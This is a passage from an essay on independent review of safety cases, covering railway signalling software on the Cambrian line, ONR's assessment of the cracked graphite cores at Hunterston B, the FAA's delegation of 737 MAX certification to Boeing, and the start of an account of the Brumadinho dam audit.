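The new standard for clients came from RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body. It sets out what a client should do while a system is being developed, installed and maintained, according to RSSB's *Client safety assurance of high integrity software-based systems for railway applications*. Network Rail's licence obliges it to follow this standard or an equivalent. Stewart noted that the standard mainly gathers practices that railways should already have been using, and that Network Rail had asked a forum of assessment bodies for views on its guidance. RSSB's *New standard helps software reliability, improves safety, and saves £8.2m* credits the standard with "significantly reducing" incidents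 involving software, but gives no incident figures, so the claim is hard to test.

ORR's handling of the second recommendation, which it marked "implemented", is less reassuring. It had asked Hitachi how the company recorded its analysis of partly failed systems and used it to prevent future errors. Hitachi answered "See previous response", referring to a general description of its procedures. Hitachi also said that independent assessors had examined all its projects, but they had examined the Cambrian lines project too. On reused products, it said it now followed a European guide to "cross acceptance", which means accepting a product because it has been approved elsewhere, and had applied this process in France and Morocco. This was more relevant, but the published reply gives no example of the process catching a difference between two railways.

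HS1, the operator of another line with Ansaldo signalling, gave ORR a better answer. It traced where its system stored temporary speed limits, worked out what would happen to them if each part restarted, and explained why the Cambrian failure could not occur there.

Lloyd's Register Rail, by then part of Ricardo, told RAIB that it had revised its methods, partly to gain national accreditation. It now checked more systematically that a project had recorded its assumptions and had evidence for every safety requirement linked to a hazard. Those checks might well have exposed the unwritten need for separate routes, or the emptiness of test 27. The changes it listed do not cover how to judge another body's review.

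*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, Network Rail's slides for sharing the lessons, covers the faults in the software and the approval process. It leaves out the assessor's finding and Network Rail's own shortcomings as client.

After a restart, staff at Machynlleth at first re-entered every limit by hand and ran a test train. Later they checked the reloaded limits with a separate data logger, an independent check that the GEST screen had not provided. A software update in March 2019 removed the cause of the type of restart that happened in 2017. Stewart records that, a year later, Network Rail reported that the radio block centre had not restarted itself since the update.

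The permanent fix keeps the temporary limits in memory that survives a restart, as the French line had done for years. Hitachi planned to reuse the French version of GEST to manage them. Tests showed that the 2017 failure could no longer happen, but the case for the new software's integrity relies on compliance with software development standards. Stewart explains that testing was not a significant part of the case, because tests cannot guarantee how software will behave. Bearfield and colleagues caution that nobody has clearly proved a practical link between following such standards and the resulting failure rate.

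A body that ORR calls "NCB" assessed that compliance, and Network Rail's review panel made the final check. NCB is almost certainly Network Certification Body, which NCB Rail Assurance's *About us* describes as "an independent subsidiary of Network Rail". If so, the client, Network Rail, owned the body that assessed the repair.

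## Nuclear regulation: the cracked graphite cores at Hunterston B

In March 2018 EDF inspected one of the two reactors at Hunterston B, its nuclear power station on the west coast of Scotland, and found more cracks in the graphite core than the safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut for almost two and a half years while EDF tried to show that it could run safely. On the Cambrian line, the assessor had asked a good question but accepted a poor answer. At Hunterston the nuclear regulator, ONR, asked the questions, and EDF could not restart either reactor until ONR agreed.

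### Three layers of review

EDF's independent nuclear safety assessors examine a safety case before it leaves the company. The case also goes to EDF's nuclear safety committee. Every operator's licence requires the operator to set up and consult such a committee, and at least one member from outside the operator's business must attend each meeting. ONR's specialist inspectors then decide whether to accept the case. EDF pays for its assessors and committee and helps to pay for ONR through charges on the industry, but only ONR has the legal power to keep a reactor shut.

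ONR also tells its inspectors what to look for in an operator's internal reviewers. Its current guidance, which came after the Hunterston decisions, defines challenge as questioning a decision and requiring an explanation or justification for it. Those who challenge should not manage the work, have a stake in it or have helped to develop the idea. They need a route to the board and the authority to advise managers to stop an activity. Managers should reply formally to a letter of concern and record their reasons if they choose not to act. Somebody should later check that the agreed actions solved the problem. The guidance separates advice from challenge, but it sets no rule on how an operator should fund its reviewers.

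ONR adds that when it has confidence in an operator's internal challenge, it can direct its own effort elsewhere. This is a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it makes the layers of review depend on one another. If the internal reviewers are weaker than ONR believes, ONR may give too little scrutiny to the operators that need it most.

Little is public about what the internal layers of review contributed at Hunterston. In its decision on Reactor 3, ONR cites the assessors' statement and the minutes of an April 2020 committee meeting as confirmation that EDF had followed its own process. ONR does not describe any objection in either document.

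### More cracks than the limit

Each Hunterston core contains about 3,000 graphite bricks, with channels for the uranium fuel and for 81 control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. Keys and slots called keyways hold the bricks in line. Decades of radiation shrink the graphite until cracks start at the keyways, and nobody can replace the bricks. If enough of them crack, a channel may bend so far that a rod jams, or loose graphite may block the gas that cools the fuel. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), its decision report on Reactor 3, also describes the backups. Twelve of the rods have extra joints so that they can enter a distorted core, and these twelve alone can shut the reactor down. A nitrogen system can then keep it shut down.

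In the safety case in force in March 2018, EDF committed not to run a reactor with more than 350 cracked bricks, a limit it called the operational allowance. It also claimed to have shown that the core would still function with 700, the damage tolerance level.

EDF lowers cameras into about a tenth of the fuel channels, and a statistical program called CrackSim estimates the state of the rest. Before the March inspection, EDF had told ONR how it would respond to different results. If it found more than 13 newly cracked bricks in a representative sample of channels, it would need a new safety case.

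The inspection, which two ONR inspectors attended, found 25 cracked bricks. Eleven had cracked because a crack in a neighbouring brick was opening, an effect EDF's forecasts had not allowed for. At 99.9% confidence, CrackSim's estimate for the whole core was 505 cracked bricks. Even its middle estimate was 377. EDF kept the reactor shut and carried out more inspections that summer, eventually covering about 30% of the channels.

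### The case for Reactor 4

EDF sought to restart Reactor 4 first, because its core was about nine months younger. An inspection in October 2018 put the number of cracked bricks at 319, which was within the limit but likely to exceed it soon. In its new safety case, EDF raised the operational allowance to 700 and the damage tolerance level to 1,331. It argued that its forecast of the cracking was pessimistic, that the core could tolerate much more, and that the margin between the forecast and the tolerable level would cover any error. It also pointed out that after another four months Reactor 4 would still have fewer cracked bricks than camera inspections had already found in Reactor 3.

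The Office for Nuclear Regulation's graphite inspector examined these claims in *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019). The comparison with Reactor 3 held for the total number of cracked bricks, with a forecast of 467 in Reactor 4 against 505 in Reactor 3. But Reactor 4 had a group of bricks prone to early cracking, and EDF expected 59 of the reactor's bricks to have at least two full-height cracks, compared with 46 in Reactor 3. Two such cracks split a brick into halves that can move more freely. EDF therefore could not rely on the comparison alone, and needed its separate analysis of how much damage the core could withstand.

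CrackSim also gave zero probability to an intact brick breaking at once into three or more pieces. ONR asked its Graphite Technical Advisory Committee, a panel of independent experts, to review this assumption. The panel knew of a brick that had been whole in 2017 and a year later had two full-height cracks and three partial ones. It thought immediate multiple cracking very unlikely but said it "cannot be eliminated completely at this stage". EDF reran the forecasts without the assumption, including a worst case in which partial cracks immediately became full ones.

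ONR also consulted statisticians at the Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL), a government research body. They warned that a 99.9% confidence level might not cover errors in the model's assumptions, especially for severe cracking, which had rarely been seen on camera. They considered EDF's reruns a suitable way to deal with this. The inspector then accepted the forecasts, because even the results of the reruns stayed below the proposed allowance.

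One disagreement began inside EDF. Its engineers estimated that, with fuel in place, graphite debris would dangerously block a fuel channel less than once in 100,000 years of operation. An EDF verifier thought the judgements behind this figure were too uncertain and preferred a range from once in 10,000 years to once in a million years. The inspector agreed, and added that the engineers had considered only a particular worst-case shape of debris and ignored the pieces that cameras had found. ONR used the most cautious figure in the verifier's range, once in 10,000 years, so EDF had to treat a blockage as an accident that the station must be able to withstand.

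The inspector also asked what would happen if badly cracked bricks clustered together. EDF measured the fraction of a control rod's flexibility that a distorted channel would use up, with a value above 1 meaning the rod might jam. In normal running, 63 of 64 random arrangements of about 525 cracked bricks gave values between 0.1 and 0.3. The other gave 0.4, entirely because of four bricks around one rod. That was still safe, but EDF usually tested only ten arrangements, which could easily miss a worse cluster. ONR asked for more evidence in future cases. EDF later tested fifty arrangements and found no new outliers, but the inspector still wanted enough margin to absorb a doubling of the distortion.

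### The earthquake analysis

The hardest claim to establish was that the control rods would go in during an earthquake expected only once in 10,000 years. In EDF's earlier computer model, keys overloaded during the shaking did not fail until the next run. ONR had told EDF to correct this before asking for a higher allowance. When EDF let the keys fail during the shaking, some runs gave values above 1.

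EDF attributed some of these results to the unrealistic symmetry of a nearly intact core, and the inspector agreed. For runs with more serious cracking, EDF revised its model of the building that transmits the shaking to the core. With the revised model, the shaking was much gentler and the distortions fell to acceptable levels. The inspector noticed that EDF could demonstrate earthquake safety only with the new building model, so ONR had a civil engineer assess it. The engineer was satisfied but asked for a check with harsher assumptions about the building, which the case also passed.

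An engineer who changes an input after an unwelcome result may be correcting a mistake, but somebody else needs to check the correction. At Hunterston B, ONR's 2019 review missed two errors that EDF later found. EDF had not properly represented the building's rocking motion, and the keys aligning each brick with the one above were up to 45% weaker than it had assumed. Reactor 4 had run for four months on the earlier figures.

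EDF corrected them in its case for Reactor 3, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assessed in *An operational safety case for Hunterston B R3 to a core burn-up* (2020). Many of the claims in this case came from the Reactor 4 case. The inspector accepted the analysis of normal running after checking that the graphite in both reactors was losing weight, weakening and cracking in the same way. The earthquake analysis needed a fresh review because its inputs had changed.

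With stronger shaking and weaker keys, the model predicted about 400 overloaded connections between the ends of bricks, each of which might crack a brick during the earthquake. About half were among intact bricks, where a single narrow crack would do little harm. The other 200 could produce bricks with two or more full-height cracks. The damage state that EDF used to represent twelve months of operation already included 110 such bricks, so the total could reach 310, more than the 300 that EDF had shown the core could tolerate.

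EDF at first gave only a general assurance that the damage would stay within the tolerance level. ONR's inspectors did not accept this and asked for a quantified margin. EDF then calculated that the earthquake would create at most 100 more of these bricks. With the 49 it forecast after six months, the total was about 150, half the tolerable number.

To reach this figure, EDF raised its new estimate of the end keys' strength by about 50%, which offset much of the reduction from the correction. Part of the increase came from using the middle of a range of test results instead of the lowest. The inspector was uneasy about this because the low results came from a particular arrangement of keys, not random variation. But using the lowest result would not have reduced the margin much, and the model left out friction, which would have reduced the forces. The inspector accepted the answer and recommended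 that EDF establish the strength figure more reliably before using it again.

ONR rated both safety cases amber when EDF first submitted them. In each case the inspector would not continue until EDF had supplied the missing evidence.

### Two forecasts of the same core

For Reactor 3, ONR also compared EDF's forecast with one by HSL. It first asked EDF to add the results of a January 2020 inspection of Reactor 4, which had come too late for the original submission. The forecasts below are for the end of a six-month run, at 99.9% confidence.

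| Type of brick | EDF's forecast | HSL's forecast | Damage tolerance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cracked bricks | 781 | 760 | 1,331 |
| One crack, open by more than 12 mm | 22 | 2 | 200 |
| Two or more full-height cracks | 49 | 45 | 300 |
| Three or more full-height cracks | 9 | 24 | 100 |

The two forecasts have similar totals, but HSL expected almost three times as many bricks with three or more cracks. Camera inspections had not yet found any such bricks, so both forecasts of this damage were largely extrapolation. ONR was reassured that both forecasts were well below the tolerance level, but it treated their disagreement as a reason to permit only short periods of operation.

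In its assessment of EDF's model of how the graphite ages, the Office for Nuclear Regulation records that researchers at the University of Manchester worked with HSL on a separate model. Their model predicted somewhat more key failures and larger distortions in an earthquake than EDF's. The graphite inspector judged the differences negligible for a six-month run. But when EDF exaggerated them as a test, its method of showing safety no longer worked for much older cores.

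### Short permissions, then closure

ONR allowed Reactor 4 to run for about four months from August 2019, and Reactor 3 for about six months from August 2020. Later in 2020, after reviewing new inspections, it gave Reactor 4 a similar period. It set each limit by the energy the core had produced, because damage to the graphite depends on irradiation rather than elapsed time.

The inspector warned in 2020 that EDF's method was "approaching its limit of viability". To justify a longer life, EDF would have to give up some of the cautious assumptions that had made its case convincing and show how large the remaining uncertainties were. Nuclear Engineering International reported that on 13 April 2021 ONR let both reactors run for about six more months before EDF began removing the fuel. EDF, not ONR, had decided that this would be the last run. Reactor 3 shut permanently in November 2021 and Reactor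 4 in January 2022.

### Did the limits move to fit the cracks?

Campaigners against the station objected that EDF and ONR had raised the limits once the cracks exceeded them. Some had distrusted the cores for years. Salisbury CND, an anti-nuclear group, cites the engineer John Large, who wrote in 2006 of "significant uncertainties" over the strength of graphite cores in reactors of this type.

The sequence of events supports the campaigners. The allowance doubled from 350 to 700 after Reactor 3 had passed 350. A year later EDF dropped the allowance, when its forecast for Reactor 3 was 781, which would have exceeded the new limit too. According to World Nuclear News' *EDF Energy graphite review gets regulatory guidance*, ONR had earlier told EDF to define the graphite limits that would mark the end of generation, but repeated changes to the limit make that end point hard to recognise.

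According to ONR, the allowance of 350 cracked bricks never marked the point at which the core became unsafe. The graphite inspector called it "effectively arbitrary". EDF had set it above the damage it expected and below the damage it had shown to be tolerable. The inspector thought dropping the allowance made no practical difference, because the tolerance level and the limit on running time remained. The number of cracked bricks is also a crude measure of danger, since a brick with one narrow crack behaves almost like an intact one. Between the cases for Reactor 4 and Reactor 3, the tolerance level for all cracked bricks stayed at 1,331, but the number that could have two or more full-height cracks fell from 400 to 300.

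This is a good answer to the charge that 351 cracked bricks were dangerous. It is less convincing on the allowance, which was useful because EDF had committed itself to the number in advance. The margins had also narrowed. EDF Energy told the public that inspections would let it show that the reactor "operates with large margins". In normal running, Reactor 3's rod channels could distort about five times as much as predicted before a rod might jam. In the severe earthquake, the factor was about two with twelve months' further damage, and between 1 and 1.8 at the tolerance level, where 1 means no margin. By 2020 ONR was accepting a case with much smaller margins, though it did not simply approve whatever limit the cracks required.

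### A design change at the EPR

At Hunterston, ONR could ask for better evidence and shorter periods of operation, but the core could not be replaced. Regulators have more options while a reactor is still being designed. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish nuclear regulators jointly objected to the design of the EPR, a large reactor from EDF and the French manufacturer Areva. One set of computers controlled the plant in normal operation, and another was supposed to protect it if control failed. The regulators found the two so closely interconnected that they might fail together, much as a single fault on the Cambrian line disabled both the speed limits and the screen for checking them.

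For the British version, EDF and Areva restricted communication between the systems and added a backup protection system that did not use computers. The backup gave the plant another way to shut down if the systems failed together, whereas further analysis might have made such a failure look less likely. Britain's regulator gave the design final acceptance in December 2012.

### Why EDF had to answer

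EDF kept supplying evidence because it could not sell electricity from Hunterston without ONR's agreement. It had argued that keeping Reactor 4 shut for months would mean "substantial lost generation", so leaving ONR's questions unanswered was expensive. ONR did not need to issue a formal refusal to get the evidence. An independent assessor whom the client may overrule does not have this leverage.

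That power would have achieved less if ONR had lacked the expertise to question EDF. Reactors of this type exist only in Britain, and EDF and its contractors held most of the detailed knowledge of their cores. ONR had its own graphite specialists and employed outside scientists to build alternative models. A regulator that delegates its review to the manufacturer's staff, as the American aviation regulator did with the Boeing 737 MAX, may lose the ability to judge the manufacturer's answers. Even so, ONR's experts did not find the errors in the 2019 earthquake analysis before EDF did.

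New inspection data probably mattered most. Before March 2018, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had accepted a safety case whose forecasts left out cracks spreading from one brick to the next, and camera images exposed the omission. EDF had chosen its threshold of 13 bricks before seeing the images, which made the result hard to explain away. When an inspection at EDF's Heysham 2 station found a single crack of this kind, the reactors there and at its Torness station needed a safety case for continued operation, according to ONR's report on restarting one of them.

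ONR also published its reasons, including details an operator might have preferred to keep private, such as the amber ratings, the change to the building model and the 45% error. Inspectors who expect their reports to be published have a reason to record their doubts and explain why they no longer matter. But the detailed reports on Reactors 3 and 4 came out in the same month as the permissions, too late for an outside engineer to cite them in an objection before the restart.

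## Boeing 737 MAX: review delegated to the manufacturer's staff

To certify an aircraft in the United States, the manufacturer shows that its design complies with each applicable rule. For systems such as the flight controls, it also writes a system safety assessment, which lists the ways the system can fail, grades their effects and argues that the dangerous failures are sufficiently unlikely. American certification does not use safety cases in the British sense, but these assessments are comparable because they also contain claims that depend on evidence and assumptions, and somebody has to decide whether the claims are sound. For the Boeing 737 MAX, another Boeing employee usually made that decision.

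The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, certified the first version of the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing another 157. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to such a malfunction within about four seconds.

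### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. Under the FAA's scheme for companies, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), engineers employed by Boeing and known as authorised representatives made "findings of compliance" on the FAA's behalf. In aviation, such a finding is a decision that a design meets a rule, unlike a British assessor's finding, which is an objection.

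After the second crash, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office had to supervise Boeing's delegated staff and review the work the FAA had not delegated, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

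The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. Certification plans set out how Boeing would show compliance. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans by late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all 91 by March 2017. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the initial share higher, at about 40%, but also found that it grew. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, then delegated the final approval to Boeing late in the process.

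### Where the four seconds came from

The assumed pilot response time came from FAA guidance for test flights. Test pilots who deliberately cause a fault wait before correcting it, to allow for the slower reactions of an airline crew. The delay is often one second to recognise the fault and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported these times, and traced the three seconds to a period decades earlier when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so Boeing could use the standard figure without producing evidence.

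Boeing turned this instruction for test pilots into a design assumption. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail that tilts the nose up or down, by 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without difficulty. After eight seconds it would have moved about 2.2 degrees. Delay also makes recovery harder, because turning the manual trim wheel takes more force as the stabiliser moves further and the aircraft flies faster.

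A NASA study found that working airline pilots needed substantially longer to react, even to events they were expecting. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

This result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, and Boeing said it had not been required to. One pilot's result cannot show how quickly most crews would react, but it was a good reason to test more crews.

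Boeing had also carried over its assumptions about how crews would respond to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It did not formally validate them for the MAX. As with the signalling on the Cambrian line, a claim was reused after the circumstances had changed. Earlier 737s had no MCAS, but on the MAX a false reading could trigger it, and the crew might then have to deal with several misleading warnings while the stabiliser pushed the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not adequately considered what else might distract a crew from noticing that the stabiliser was moving.

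### How reaction time set the hazard grade

Aircraft engineers grade the effect of a failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the effect, the less likely the failure has to be. In 2016 a Boeing hazard assessment concluded that an unwanted MCAS activation would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. Boeing assumed the pilot would react in four seconds, so it could give the failure a lower grade.

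The grade mattered because MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time and did not compare their readings. In its guidance on fail-safe design, the FAA tells engineers to assume that any single part can fail. If Boeing had graded an unwanted activation as catastrophic, it would have found it very hard to defend a design in which one bad sensor could cause it.

For the failure that Boeing graded hazardous, the maximum acceptable probability was one in 10 million. Boeing's calculation included a one-in-1,000 probability that the aircraft would be flying in a particular part of its range of speeds and angles. The system itself therefore had to meet only a one-in-10,000 target:

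1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not standard practice, because the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

Boeing also analysed combinations of failures, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had already graded that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. It therefore overlooked the simpler failure that later occurred on both flights, in which a single sensor gave false readings.

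Boeing also assumed that pilots would return the aircraft to balanced flight after each unwanted activation, and therefore that several activations would be no worse than one. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

### More power, the same safety assessment

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a change that let MCAS operate at low speed and gave it more power to move the stabiliser.

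Boeing did not update the system safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because it reasoned that high speed was the critical case. The assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, but the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Chief project engineer Michael Teal, one of the managers who approved the change, later told the House Transportation Committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers.

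Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the approved change. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, but together they meant that pilots had to recognise a malfunction in software they had never heard of.

### What the FAA knew

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabiliser. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed to the plan.

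Some of the failure to communicate was inside the FAA. Its test pilots knew in 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speed. However, according to The Columbian, the FAA engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment did not know about MCAS's extra power when he recommended delegating approval of the assessment to Boeing.

Closer reading might not have been enough, because the FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment while the important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal documents. Other details of MCAS were scattered across several submissions, many of them revised from paperwork for the previous 737. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that, after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from the safety assessment. A reviewer could have confirmed that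 the expected documents were there without learning that the aircraft's safety depended on a pilot's reaction time. To learn this, the FAA would have had to ask for the analysis behind the summary.

### Who could have reopened the question

Boeing's authorised representatives were in the best position to review MCAS. In 2015 one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS worked against the pilot's adjustments, a representative raised concerns about false sensor readings. Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted these concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but acknowledged that a pilot who fought MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning with the stabiliser far out of position.

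These objections were correct, and they were raised more than two years before the first crash. The House Transportation Committee found that the representative who raised the 2016 concerns did not pass them to the FAA, and that at least four representatives knew of the simulator result and never reported it. The committee acknowledged that not all these omissions broke FAA rules. Boeing's procedures told representatives to try to resolve a problem internally first, and if they spoke to FAA engineers about a technical matter, they had to send a summary to Boeing's delegated organisation.

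The FAA could also have kept the approval of MCAS for itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. With full information, FAA engineers would probably have asked for a separate analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser to change how the controls felt to the pilot, a purpose the regulations were not written for. That judgement seems plausible, but it assumes the FAA had enough suitable staff. The FAA had very few specialists in how crews interact with aircraft systems, whereas Britain's nuclear regulator had its own graphite specialists for Hunterston B.

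In January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA analysed MCAS in detail for the first time. Several of its engineers said they had never before seen a full description of how the software worked. FAA managers were still reviewing the report of this analysis when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and they never finalised it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

### A new aircraft on a 1967 certificate

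The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer can amend an existing certificate by showing that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, comply with the rules. It does not have to reassess the rest of the aircraft.

MCAS exposed a gap in this rule. Adding it did not affect the angle-of-attack sensors, which were the same as on the previous 737, but MCAS acted on their readings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change". The FAA relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one. Its engineers did not consider the software new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it.

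Boeing also did not identify MCAS as subject to a newer rule on designing equipment for flight crews, so nobody devised tests of how pilots would cope with it. The FAA let Boeing leave out a modern alerting system that helps crews decide which warning to deal with first, because it accepted that installing one would be impractical and expensive. When Boeing asked for such exceptions, it argued that unfamiliar features might confuse experienced 737 pilots. But some pilots went straight to the MAX, including the first officer on the Ethiopian flight.

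Boeing had a financial reason to keep the differences small. It had agreed to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Simulator sessions might have tested the four-second assumption on ordinary airline pilots if instructors had included an MCAS failure.

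The investigators agreed that following the rules had not been enough. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Two senior House Republicans said in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement* that the FAA's process had been followed, but that the FAA and Boeing had to re-evaluate their assumptions.

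The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff went further in their report, accusing Boeing of concealment and the FAA of succumbing to "regulatory capture". The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to treat its language with caution, but its account of the simulator result and the ignored concerns relies largely on Boeing's own documents.

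### Pressure on the delegated staff

In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee.

These percentages are high for people who were supposed to act for the regulator, but they cover only those who replied and do not show which decisions the pressure affected. The evidence about the MAX itself is mixed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported signs of undue pressure on representatives working on the aircraft, but according to Insurance Journal, the pressure the inspector general found at Boeing during the same period did not relate directly to the MAX.

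In the documented failures, representatives agreed to play down the MCAS software, accepted colleagues' reassurances, or kept the simulator result to themselves. No published finding shows that a manager ordered a representative to approve MCAS. Fear may have contributed to these failures, but so may loyalty to colleagues and the lack of a clear duty to tell the FAA.

In a draft internal survey of FAA staff from 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

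### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work because the workload is enormous and manufacturers employ many of the people who know their aircraft best. To check everything itself, the FAA would have needed far more than 24 engineers for Boeing, many of them recruited from the industry. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator remains sufficiently involved. It also noted that US airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years.

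That record is good evidence that delegation can work, though it covers many aircraft designed before the MAX and reflects many safeguards besides certification. The MAX itself is better evidence for the argument about expertise. Boeing's representatives identified the single sensor and the repeated activations as possible dangers, while most of the FAA did not understand MCAS at all. The FAA had delegated to people who could find the problem, but it had no reliable way to hear from them.

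Delegation works less well for assumptions that the manufacturer has an interest in protecting. A Boeing engineer was well placed to check how fast the stabiliser moved, but challenging the four-second figure was much harder because it could have led to a redesign, simulator training and a large bill. The FAA could have delegated the check on the stabiliser's speed and reviewed the four-second figure itself.

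### The 2020 law and its effects

Congress adopted a version of this division in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act bars the FAA from delegating the review of a system safety assessment until the FAA has reviewed and validated its assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. If these rules had applied to the MAX, Boeing would have had to disclose how MCAS worked, and the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption.

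The Act also gives the FAA a say in who becomes an authorised representative, protects representatives' right to speak to FAA staff and prohibits managers from interfering with their work, although the representatives remain Boeing employees.

Validating an assumption requires a test that the manufacturer cannot influence. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" this testing.

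An expert panel required by the Act made 53 recommendations on delegation, 44 of them to Boeing. The FAA announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted them all. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported that the panel credited Boeing with reducing opportunities for interference by reorganising how its representatives were managed. But Boeing employees doubted that the company's wider safety reforms would last. In October, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA still had difficulty dealing with allegations of undue pressure, this time in Boeing's factories.

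The FAA has nevertheless continued to delegate to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some newly built MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is fit to fly, which is separate from approving a new design.

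The Changed Product Rule, which covers derivative aircraft, has been slower to change. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported that the FAA's timetable for acting on the inspector general's 14 recommendations ran to the end of 2025. The DOT Office of Inspector General still lists two as open, including the one to update this rule.

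## Who pays the assessor: the Brumadinho dam and the Gujarat experiment

At Boeing, the manufacturer's own employees reviewed its design. The Brazilian state of Minas Gerais tried to avoid that conflict of interest by requiring mining companies to use outside dam auditors, but the companies still chose and paid them. In September 2018 the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, declared that a dam belonging to the mining company Vale was stable. Four months later the dam collapsed and killed 270 people. One disaster can't show whether hiring and paying the auditor differently would have changed the result, but economists have tested such a change on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

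### The collapse

Dam I at Vale's Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine, near the town of Brumadinho, held back tailings, the wet waste from processing ore. It failed at about 12.28 p.m. on 25 January 2019, in clear view of video cameras (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019, *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*). The state prosecutors' office, Ministério Público de Minas Gerais, timed the collapse from the footage for its indictment. The dam was breaking across its full width within seven seconds of the first visible deformation.

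The tailings had liquefied, meaning the waterlogged material suddenly lost its strength and flowed like a liquid. More than 600 workers used the offices, canteen and workshops directly below the dam. Jasi reports in *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse* that Vale's own emergency plan and supporting studies had estimated that the mud would reach the offices in about a minute. The workers would have almost no time to escape, so their safety depended on the dam not failing.

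An external auditor in Minas Gerais could conclude that a dam's stability was guaranteed, that it was not guaranteed, or that missing data made a conclusion impossible. Either of the last two conclusions gave the dam higher priority for a visit by state inspectors, so a positive declaration removed one reason for the state to inspect it.

### A factor of safety of 1.09

Engineers express a dam's margin against collapse as a factor of safety:

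factor of safety = strength resisting a slide / load driving it.

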